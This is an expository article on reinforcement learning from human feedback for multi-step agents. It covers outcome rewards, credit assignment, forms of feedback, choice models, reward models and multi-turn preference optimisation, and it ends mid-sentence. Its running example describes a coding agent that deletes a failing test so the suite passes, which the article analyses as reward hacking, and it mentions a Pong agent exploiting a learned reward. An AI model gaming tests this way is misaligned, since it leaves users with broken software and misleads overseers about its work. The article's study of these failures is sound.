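# Training multi-step agents on rich human feedback: comparisons, corrections, comments and judgements in context

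## How agents are trained on reward, and what one number leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards, and training makes the actions that preceded high reward more frequent. An agent can be a robot arm, a player of video games, or a language model that searches the web and edits files. Traditionally, its designers wrote the reward in advance, as a formula or a game score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge what the agent does and the reward comes from their judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference as mostly one of timing, because in RLHF people define and refine the objective while the agent learns instead of fixing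 it beforehand. With either method, an agent that takes dozens of steps often gets a single number for all of them.

### Two ways to make a test pass

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. For example, someone asks one to fix a program that fails a date-handling test, and it makes two attempts. In run A, which takes 12 steps, the agent edits the date parser at step 3 without reading the configuration file, then deletes the failing test at step 11. In run B, which takes 20 steps, it reads the configuration file, corrects it and leaves the test alone. The test suite passes at the end of both runs.

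The model that chooses the agent's next action from what it has seen so far is the *policy*. A *step* is one action and what follows from it, such as a command and its output. A *run* is everything the agent observes and does on one task, from start to finish; researchers usually write "trajectory" or "rollout". If step $t$ earns reward $r_t$, the *return* of a run of $T$ steps is

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t,$$

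where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Coding agents often receive nothing until the end and then an *outcome reward*, one number for the whole run: 1 if the tests pass, 0 if they don't. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives $\gamma=1$, no discounting, as the usual choice for language models, and under it runs A and B tie at 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ the result is worse than a tie. Run A scores about 0.90 and run B about 0.83, because deleting a test is quicker than finding the fault.

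A run can succeed in spite of a bad step, so training needs something finer than the return. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in the same situation. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it as

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the return to expect from situation $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ the return to expect after taking action $a$ there. Suppose that just before step 3 the agent has a 50% chance of ending with a passing suite, and that the chance falls to 40% if it edits the parser blind. The blind edit then has an advantage of −0.1. *Credit assignment* is the job of working out which steps deserve the praise or blame for a result. It is easiest when the data are *on-policy*, meaning that the same version of the model that is being trained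 produced the runs; older runs show the habits of a policy that no longer exists.

*Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward did not want. Step 11 of run A, where the agent deletes the test, is an example. If the agent had an even chance of success before step 11, and deleting the test guarantees that the suite passes, the deletion has an advantage of +0.5. Even a perfect credit-assignment method, using only the test result, would therefore identify step 11 as a step to reinforce.

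### Tokens and turns

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and so "action" can mean two things. At the token level each token is an action, and the situation is all the text so far. At the turn level the action is the model's whole response, reasoning and command together, and the situation is the state of the interaction when the response begins. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents by whole responses, sets the two definitions side by side. They fit together, since the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

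$$\pi(a_k\mid s_k)=\prod_{t}\pi(o_{k,t}\mid s_k,\,o_{k,<t}).$$

*MARSHAL* (2025) uses this nesting for language models that learn strategic games by self-play. Each turn is a move in the game, made up of the tokens the model writes. Run A has 12 actions at the turn level and, at 500 tokens a turn, 6,000 at the token level.

The choice starts to matter when the agent uses tools. While the model is writing, each new situation is the old one plus one token, but when a command returns, its output adds a whole block of text that the model did not write. According to *Turn-PPO* (2025), these jumps make training noisier for the network that estimates $V$, so token-level advantages are harder to estimate accurately. Rewards also come per turn, because the environment executes a command only when it is complete. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns the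 reward for a turn to its last token and zero to every other token.

### The RLHF recipe

The standard RLHF method for language models was developed for single answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers for some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each. The team broke the rankings into pairwise comparisons and used them to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that people would prefer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training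 increased the score minus a penalty at every token for drifting from the model trained on the demonstrations. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a policy optimised hard against it will exploit its mistakes.

The method worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the setting was simpler than an agent's. As Lambert points out, each run consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. In the date example, however, step 3 determines what the agent sees at step 4. Later recipes added reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify, such as passing tests. The 1 or 0 that a coding agent receives usually comes from this kind of check.

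Two algorithms for the reinforcement learning recur throughout this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does the same, but samples a group of runs on one task and measures each run against the group's average. GRPO therefore needs no second network to estimate $V$, which, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, is typically as large as the policy itself. In its usual form the advantage of run $i$ is

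$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If runs A and B are in a group of eight with two other passes and four failures, the mean reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and every passing run gets an advantage of +1. GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage (*Resolving Action Bottleneck*, 2026), so training encourages the deletion at step 11 of run A as much as it encourages opening the configuration file in run B. If all eight runs pass, each advantage is zero and the group's only gradient comes from the drift penalty (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025).

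### Two complaints about a single scalar

People who object to training on "a single scalar reward" may have either of two faults in mind, and the remedies differ.

An outcome reward gives a long run one number, which doesn't show where the run went wrong. Run A's reward, for example, doesn't single out step 3 or step 11.

A single number can also combine several values without a record of how someone traded them off. This happened in InstructGPT, even though each of its runs was only one answer long. In the evaluations, contractors recorded separately whether an answer followed the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice, among other things, but the reward model had a single output. When the criteria clashed, for instance because a user had asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, then asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness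 first in the final evaluation. They were open about this and left the harder design decisions to later work. An answer could rank high under the training priorities and low under the evaluation priorities, and nobody could tell from its score which priorities had been applied.

Scoring every step of run A would show where the agent went wrong, but if each score lumps speed together with honesty, the trade-off stays hidden. Separate marks for correctness and for care, given once at the end, would expose the trade-off and leave the location dark. (Whether some single number could in principle express every goal is a further, theoretical question.)

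### At most one bit per run

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a pass-or-fail reward can teach. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the policy passes a task with probability $p$, the result of one run carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 at $p=0.5$. For a task that the agent passes one time in eight it is 0.54, and for a task that it always passes it is zero.

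Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, based a training method on this curve. When a coding agent fails most of its eight runs on a task, they restart it partway through a successful run; when it passes most of them, they restart it partway through a failed one. Both bring the pass rate closer to a half. With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in 66 hours instead of 133. The scores average repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so the exact speedup is somewhat uncertain. The method makes better use of the reward but doesn't change what it measures, so runs A and B still both earn 1 at any pass rate.

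Because of that tie, reward alone doesn't determine which policy training produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that every policy that always passes has the same expected reward, whether it repeats one passing output or spreads itself over all of them. A policy that always passes by deleting the test therefore earns the same reward as one that always passes without deleting it. The drift penalty does break the tie, but in a way that nobody chose. At the exact optimum of reward minus penalty, two outputs with equal reward keep the relative frequency they had in the starting model. If the starting model deleted the test twice as often as it changed the configuration file, the ideally trained model does too.

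Rewards also provide little information over a whole training run. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, whereas ordinary supervised training draws information from every token. The company then trained only a small add-on to the model, with about 3 million parameters, and reinforcement learning worked as well as when it trained all 8 billion. We would expect this result if the model had little information to store, but it does not prove that the 320,000-bit figure is right.

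Training on reward plainly works, even though the reward carries very little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, offers an explanation that seems roughly right. Supervised training supplies many bits, most of them about details of wording that don't affect success, while the few bits from the reward all concern the task. A strong pretrained model may need only a small change, and a few bits about the task are enough for that. They are not enough for learning a language from scratch, or for starting on a task at which the model never succeeds.

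The essay assumes, in a footnote, that the reward is correctly specified. In Run A it isn't, because the reward bit records whether the test suite passes, while the person wanted the dates fixed. So the case for richer feedback depends at least as much on what the bits measure as on how many there are.

### What a person could add

Someone who reads the two runs can see all of this within minutes and has several ways of passing it on.

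| Feedback | In the date example | What it adds to "passed" |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison | B is better than A | Ranks two runs that the tests score alike |
| Marks on steps | Steps 3 and 11 of run A are bad | Locates the faults |
| A takeover | The person takes control at step 3, opens the configuration file and hands control back | Shows a better action in the situation where the agent needed one |
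| A comment | "You never checked the configuration, and deleting the test only hides the bug" | Gives place, reason and remedy together |
| A rule | Do not delete a test to make the suite pass | Covers runs that nobody has watched |

Kaufmann and colleagues count comparisons, corrections and natural language as feedback for RLHF, so the term covers more than the InstructGPT recipe. The person giving feedback does not need to be a better programmer than the agent. Zhang and colleagues compare this to sport, where a coach can improve an athlete they could never match.

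The comparison in the first row also carries no more than one bit, but the test suite could not have supplied that bit. Marks can carry more. Choosing two bad steps out of twelve means choosing one of 66 pairs, which gives about six bits if every pair was equally likely beforehand. These are upper limits, and people's feedback carries less in practice. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, even though they had passed a screening test, had written instructions, and were judging single answers, which take far less time to read than a run of 20 steps.

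## Choosing what kind of feedback to collect

Comparing two runs of an agent requires a person to read both to give one answer. Another form of feedback may suit them better, depending on whether they could do the agent's task themselves or can only tell whether it came out well.

### Seven forms of feedback

| Form | What the person sees and does | What it costs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
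| Rating | Watches one run or step and gives it a number | Little time, but the person has to keep to the same scale | How good the behaviour was, without the reason |
| Comparison | Watches two runs and picks the better one | Two runs to watch for every answer | Which is better, but not by how much |
| Demonstration | Sees the task and does it from start to finish | Skill, time and a way to operate the agent's tools | One good run |
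| Correction | Sees where a run went wrong and changes that part | Skill at the point of failure | A better action in that situation |
| Stop | Watches live and halts the agent | Constant attention, but little skill | That carrying on looked worse than doing nothing |
| Description of features | Says how good or bad a type of situation or action is | Careful thought, and a way to name the features | A value that applies to many runs |
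| Comment | Writes about whatever they noticed | Little for the writer, more for whoever has to interpret it | Possibly the place, the reason and the remedy |

Researchers used to treat some kinds of feedback separately. Preference-based reinforcement learning used relative judgements, such as comparisons and rankings, while semi-supervised reinforcement learning used absolute ones, such as scores for part of what the agent did. Kaufmann and colleagues place both within RLHF, along with advice on actions and implicit feedback, such as a frown. They leave out training on demonstrations alone, because people usually record those in advance instead of responding to the agent. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task well, and the agent then struggles to outperform that person. Many different rewards can explain the same demonstration, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour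 they would want from a machine.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions, in three groups that cover the person's experience of giving the feedback, the interface it needs, and how a reward model can use it. It also lists seven measures of feedback quality. Feedback that is easy for a person to give may be hard for a reward model to use. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a household robot might find it easiest to comment on what the robot just did, but a comment is hard to turn into a training signal. A rating from 1 to 10 is easy to train on, but the owner can't use it to explain that the cups belong in a different cupboard. Metz and colleagues also count the person's knowledge and exhaustion as part of the context of the feedback, so the same rating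 may mean something different at the end of a long shift.

### Feedback as a choice between runs

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for most of these forms. They treat each act of feedback as a choice of an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal C$, where each option stands for a run $\psi(c)$. If $r$ is the total reward of a run by the person's own standards, the chance of choosing $c$ is proportional to exp(β × reward of that run):

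$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people's choices fall, on average, a little short of the best option. The formula gives the probability distribution with the highest entropy for a given average shortfall, so it adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

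In a comparison, the person chooses between the two runs on the screen, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for fitting a reward model. In a demonstration, the person implicitly chooses one run from all the possible runs they could have performed.

Stopping the agent is a less obvious case. Suppose someone is watching run A, the one that ends with a deleted test, and sees after step 10 what the agent is about to do. They can press stop or do nothing. Pressing stop stands for steps 1 to 10 followed by no further action, and doing nothing stands for the complete run. Say the person values the halted run at 0, since the bug remains but the test still exposes it, and the complete run at −2. Then

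$$P(\text{stop})=\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-2\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}.$$

At β = 0.5 the person presses stop 73% of the time. At β = 5 they do so 99.995% of the time.

The learner has to infer the reward from the button press. Suppose it is undecided between two hypotheses. Either the person dislikes the deletion, so the complete run is worth −2, or the person only wants the suite to pass, so the complete run is worth +2. One press of the stop button shifts the odds towards the first hypothesis by a factor of $e^{2\beta}$, which is about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 5. If the person pressed stop because a meeting was starting, a learner that assumes β = 5 still concludes, with the same near-certainty, that they dislike the deletion. Doing nothing is also a choice under this model, so if the person looked away at step 11, the same learner infers that they approved of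 the deletion, again at about 22,000 to 1.

The same method works for language if each instruction stands for all the runs that fit it. For example, a robot that never moves would satisfy "Do not go into the water", but the formula makes that reading less likely because it includes the instructions the person could have given instead, such as "Stay still". To combine several kinds of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. The choice of form can also carry information, since someone who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it.

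### Where people depart from the formula

The formula depends on which options the person had in mind. A comparison specifies them, but for a stop or a demonstration they have to be guessed, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the reward estimate worse. The person must also be able to judge the runs behind the options. Someone who stops run A has to foresee the deletion, and someone who lets it continue may not have understood the command.

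In the formula, the chance of a mistake depends only on β and the difference in reward, so people confuse two runs less often when their rewards are further apart. Misclicks and misread instructions don't follow that pattern. Multiplying the probabilities also treats each piece of feedback as independent once the reward is known. Ten ratings from one tired person probably share an error, which would then be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence.

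Praise and blame depart more systematically from their literal reading, in which +1 and −1 are rewards. In experiments that Jeon and colleagues cite, people rewarded and punished an agent relative to what they expected of it, so a beginner can get +1 for a run that would get an expert −1. Jeon and colleagues suggest letting +1 stand for the run the agent produced and −1 for the run the person expected. This keeps the formula, but the learner then has to infer the expected run, which nobody has seen.

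### A ten-point scale or a thumb

A rating from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values, so it can carry up to 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for thumbs up or down. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested how much of that information people's ratings carry in practice. They recruited 90 crowdworkers to judge a robot arm that was learning to press a button. Half gave thumbs up or down and half gave numbers, for 200 three-second clips that each showed a single action. The crowdworkers weren't told that the second hundred clips were identical to the first.

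People who gave thumbs repeated their own judgement 76.3% of the time. People who gave numbers repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point of it 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Allowing a two-point difference doesn't obviously bias the comparison towards the scale, because someone choosing numbers evenly at random would come that close about 40% of the time, while someone choosing thumbs at random would match half the time. Both groups took just under half an hour, or about nine seconds a clip.

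Drift was a bigger problem. Of the 45 people who gave numbers, 27 changed their pattern of judgements significantly between the two identical halves, as did 15 of the 45 who gave thumbs. The raters also differed from each other. A typical person who gave numbers had a significantly different pattern from 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for thumbs. Two people may therefore give the same thing different scores, and one person may score it differently a quarter of an hour later.

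Yu and colleagues then trained a separate robot on each person's feedback, using the judgements directly as rewards. Robots trained on the numbers, with 5 subtracted from every rating, scored slightly lower than those trained on thumbs, by about 0.9 points of average return, which ranges from −50 to 14. The researchers also tried a filter that split each person's ratings into a good group and a bad group, as far apart as possible, and weighted each rating by its place in its group. Robots trained on the filtered numbers beat those trained on thumbs by 4.22 points. So a scale is worth using if the same person gives enough ratings to rescale, and thumbs are safer if many people give a few each. The task was easy, though, and judging one movement of an arm is much simpler than giving one number to a run of 20 steps.

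### Six types of feedback in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six types of feedback in ten environments, using a program instead of a human teacher. The types form three pairs, each with an absolute and a relative version.

| Type | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of returns into ten equal bins and scored each piece of a run from 1 to 10 |
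| Comparison | Chose the piece with the higher return and skipped near ties |
| Demonstration | Recorded an expert agent, with random behaviour as the worse alternative |
| Correction | Let an expert agent start from the same situation and kept its attempt if it did better |
| Description | Grouped similar pairs of situation and action and gave each group its average reward |
| Preference between descriptions | Chose the group with the higher average reward |

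In six of the environments, a simulated body learned to move (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid). One was a robot-arm task called sweep-into, and three were driving tasks (merging, a motorway and a roundabout). Each dataset had 10,000 pieces of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for descriptions. The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback, froze it, and trained a new agent on its scores. They repeated everything with five datasets.

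Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. Another type of feedback usually matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents that performed as well as the expert. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, even agents trained on error-free feedback performed much worse than an agent trained on the true reward.

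The success of descriptions may not carry over to feedback from people. The program labelled each group of single steps with its true average reward, and 10,000 such labels come close to revealing the reward function itself. A rating, by contrast, had to summarise up to 50 steps in one number. No person could supply descriptions that exact, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions in practice is difficult. Each feedback type also had the same number of labels, although 10,000 demonstrations would take people much longer than 10,000 ratings. The result does undermine the idea that comparisons are inherently the best data for training a reward model, but it gives little guidance on which feedback to ask for when people's time is limited.

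How strongly a reward model's scores correlated with the true reward hardly predicted how well the agent would do. The correlation was strong for most types of feedback, except demonstrations and corrections. In Ant it was high but the agent was mediocre, while in Humanoid it was lower and agents still came close to the expert, particularly with demonstrations. A team that chooses a type of feedback by the accuracy of its reward model may therefore choose the wrong one.

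Metz and colleagues simulated human error by adding random noise to the rewards used to generate the feedback. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded situations and actions instead. Reward models trained on descriptions held up best, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Agent training was often surprisingly robust to the noise, although performance suffered more in Swimmer than in Hopper or HalfCheetah. Moderate noise sometimes improved the results, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that noise keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident about pairs that are nearly equal. They note that their noise may underrepresent misclicks and misunderstandings, because it mostly reverses choices between nearly equal options, as the choice formula would predict.

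Combining all six feedback types gave mixed results. The researchers averaged the six reward models, in one version giving less weight to uncertain models. The combination matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, but in Walker2d it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Smaller trials in HalfCheetah suggest that adding a type can hurt because averaging doesn't exclude bad reward models. Every pair of types without corrections, the weakest type there, beat both of its members, while combinations with corrections did much less well.

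### Which type to ask for first

Combining types of feedback may work better in sequence. Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner that requested either a demonstration or a comparison at each of ten turns, choosing whichever should rule out more of the remaining candidate rewards. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the learner had little information, and comparisons were better later, for refining the reward estimate. The combination reached a lower error than demonstrations alone, and reached it in fewer turns than comparisons alone.

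*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this pattern. Machine teaching studies how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. In this paper, the answer is the true reward, and the teacher never makes a mistake. When the teacher gave five pieces of feedback of one type, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most, because a single demonstration implies that each action in it was at least as good as every alternative. Each comparison, correction or stop rules out only one ordering, and stops narrowed down the possible rewards the least.

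With unlimited feedback, the order changes, and comparisons narrow the possibilities most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration of run B shows that fixing the configuration beats everything else the agent could have done from the same start, but not whether deleting the test is worse than giving up and reporting failure. Comparing those two failures shows which is worse, and an agent needs to know this when it can't find the fault. Corrections can compare only runs with the same starting point, and a stop compares a run only with its own beginning.

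Stops, where a person halts the agent, are more useful than comparisons when the danger is rare and obvious. In a grid world with lava, the learner learned more from stops than from comparisons when feedback was drawn at random. People halt an agent just before it enters the lava, whereas two runs picked at random seldom differ in whether they touch it.

Larian and colleagues offer little evidence that mixing types of feedback helps in itself. Demonstrations plus one other type brought the learner's losses on unseen layouts close to zero, but so did well-chosen feedback of a single type. The choice of situations made the difference, since the learner did far better when the teacher picked layouts that exposed different parts of the reward than when the same amount of feedback was spread at random. Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the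 reward undetermined. For example, a coding agent whose practice tasks never include a configuration file can't learn how much its users care about whether it reads one, whatever form their feedback takes.

### Three questions to ask before collecting anything

If the person can do the task, it's best to start with a few demonstrations, spread over situations that differ in important ways. Once the agent is competent, corrections use the same skill but take less of the person's time, since the person acts only where the agent fails. Some comparisons are still worth collecting, because people may not do the task the way they'd want the agent to do it, and because demonstrations don't show which of two failures is worse. If the person can't do the task, it's best not to collect demonstrations or corrections.

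People who can recognise a good run should compare runs, or rate them if each person will rate enough runs to let us correct for their rating habits. People who can't judge a complete run may still recognise a disaster in progress. A stop button is useful for them, provided the learner doesn't treat every failure to press it as approval. People who can say which features matter, but not how to weigh them against each other, should write comments. If someone can do none of these things, more labels from them won't help, and either someone else should judge the work or it should be split into smaller pieces.

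People need to see enough of a run to judge it. If the screen shows only that both runs passed, even a programmer who could fix the date bug in minutes has no reason to prefer run B to run A, and may prefer A because it finished sooner. Reviewers should therefore see the commands and the changed files before they compare runs. This is particularly important because training on the judgements of people who see only part of a run can reward an agent for what it hides. If showing them more isn't possible, questions should be limited to what they can see. For example, a customer who never opens the code can still report that the invoice has the wrong date.

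## Comparing whole runs and fitting a reward model

A comparison only shows which of two runs is better, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every run, and an agent in training produces far more runs than anyone can watch. The usual solution is to collect a modest number of comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to score the remaining runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works for agents that act over many steps, and RLHF for language models grew out of its method.

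### Choosing between two short clips

An agent learning an Atari game can need thousands of hours of play, too many for a person to reward it live. Christiano and colleagues instead used a reward model, and ran three processes at once. The agent acted and trained on the reward model's predictions. A program showed a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The reward model trained on all the person's choices so far. People could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

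The reward model predicts a reward $\hat r$ for each step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)},$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $a_t$ is what it does. This is the Bradley-Terry model, the choice formula from the previous section with two options and β = 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. For "equally good", it is the average of the losses for the two possible choices.

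The same loss works on complete runs. Say a reward model's predictions add up to 2.0 for run B, which repaired the configuration file, and 0.5 for run A, which deleted the test. The predicted chance that a reviewer prefers B is

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{0.5}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}}\approx 0.82.$$

If the reviewer prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If they prefer A, it is 1.70. Training lowers the loss by widening or narrowing the gap between the two sums, and it makes larger adjustments the more the choice contradicts the prediction. The loss depends only on this gap, so sums of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on them.

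The loss also doesn't depend on how a run's total reward is divided among its steps. Run A's total of 0.5 could come from a heavy penalty at step 11 and small rewards elsewhere, or from twelve equal rewards. The model can learn which situations are good from thousands of clips of different moments, but not from one comparison of two complete runs, so some researchers ask people to mark moments within a run.

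Christiano and colleagues made two changes to the basic method to cope with human error and limited time. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the plain choice formula handles misclicks badly. This lowers the 0.82 in the example to about 0.79 and keeps the model from treating any choice as nearly impossible. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the data, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

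### What a few hundred comparisons achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The learned reward was probably smoother, because the model assigned some reward to behaviour that usually comes before success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human comparisons worked better than the program's because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

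Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, and these often trained agents about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human comparisons beat the same algorithm trained on the game score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

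The method also worked for behaviours that nobody had written a reward for. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and each robot result with human labels comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general finding.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. Choosing pairs by disagreement sometimes worked worse than choosing at random. Comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips of the same tasks. The model learned more from each longer clip but less per frame, so they chose the shortest length at which people did not spend most of their time working out what was happening.

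The timing of the comparisons mattered most. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent later reached situations that were missing from the reward model's training data. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. This is an early case of a policy exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduced the problem because people could see the strange behaviour and rate it as worse.

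### How language models made the problem one step long

RLHF for language models kept the pairwise choices, the Bradley-Terry loss and the separate reward model, but dropped the sum over steps. In the InstructGPT recipe of Ouyang and colleagues, one score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ takes the place of the sum, so the predicted preference is

$$\hat P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

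Researchers call this a bandit problem. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the episode as ending as soon as the answer receives its reward.

The one-step format made comparisons fairer because two answers to the same prompt start from the same place. The clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people usually began in different situations, so a clip could look worse because the agent had started in a difficult position. Treating an answer as one action also removes the need to divide the reward among steps. But the method cannot represent how an answer affects the rest of the conversation, so a chatbot's question to the user is judged only on how it reads, even if the user's reply would have changed everything that followed.

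### Comparing complete conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) compare two complete conversations that began with the same task, and train the policy so that each turn makes a preferred conversation more likely. They argue that judging individual turns can mislead. For example, a chatbot should usually answer a question directly, but if it lacks some information, asking for it may be better. A rater can't tell which is right without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does next.

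The test used a simulated teacher who had to explain a topic to a simulated student. Each student had a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher didn't know at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra model, rather than people, compared the conversations, using a written description of good teaching. One group of teachers trained on comparisons of complete conversations. Another trained on comparisons of two possible replies at the same turn, where Gemini had to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation.

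Gemini Ultra preferred the results of conversation-level RLHF to those of turn-level RLHF 82% of the time when the teacher model had 3 billion parameters, but only 55% of the time when it had 770 million. Two sizes are too few to show a trend.

The researchers also tried a stronger version of turn-level feedback that continued the conversation from both replies and compared the endings. It still lost to conversation-level RLHF, 41% to 59%, according to a smaller judge. They suggest that this feedback becomes outdated. The endings depend on the policy that continued the conversation, so the same reply may lead to a different ending once training has changed the policy.

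The paper's best method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a model that reads two conversations and predicts which one the judge would prefer. This model can represent someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which a reward model can't do because it puts all runs on one scale. The policy is trained against itself, and the value of a turn is the chance that the resulting conversation will beat another conversation by the same policy. At the first turn that chance is 50% on average, by symmetry. An opening question that leads to a win 60% of the time therefore has an advantage of +0.1, leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In theory, training settles on a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the teaching task, a variant of MTPO beat conversation-level RLHF 71% of the time with the smaller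 teacher and 86% with the larger one.

MTPO seems to lose little by learning only from comparisons when a numerical reward exists. In a simulated car dealership where the reward was the sale price, ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached 58.4, MTPO reached 58.6, and RLHF with a learned reward reached 53.2.

Later work has applied comparisons of complete runs to coding agents, but often without human judgements. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) treats a run as a series of commands and their outputs, and applies a Bradley-Terry model to the whole series. The preferences come from unit tests, with a run that passes preferred to one that fails. Labelling runs this way takes little effort and suits code with good tests, but it can't rank two runs that both pass or both fail.

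### Do people add up rewards?

Every Bradley-Terry model for clips described above assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge clips by *regret*, which is how much worse the agent acted than it could have. Two clips can have the same total reward even though the agent acted well in one and badly in the other.

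Take an agent that pays 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In the first clip it takes three steps and moves from distance 10 to distance 7. In the second it wanders for three steps and ends where it began, at distance 3. Both clips cost 3, so the summed-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If we write $V^*$ for the best return the agent could still get from a situation, and nothing depends on chance, the regret of a clip is

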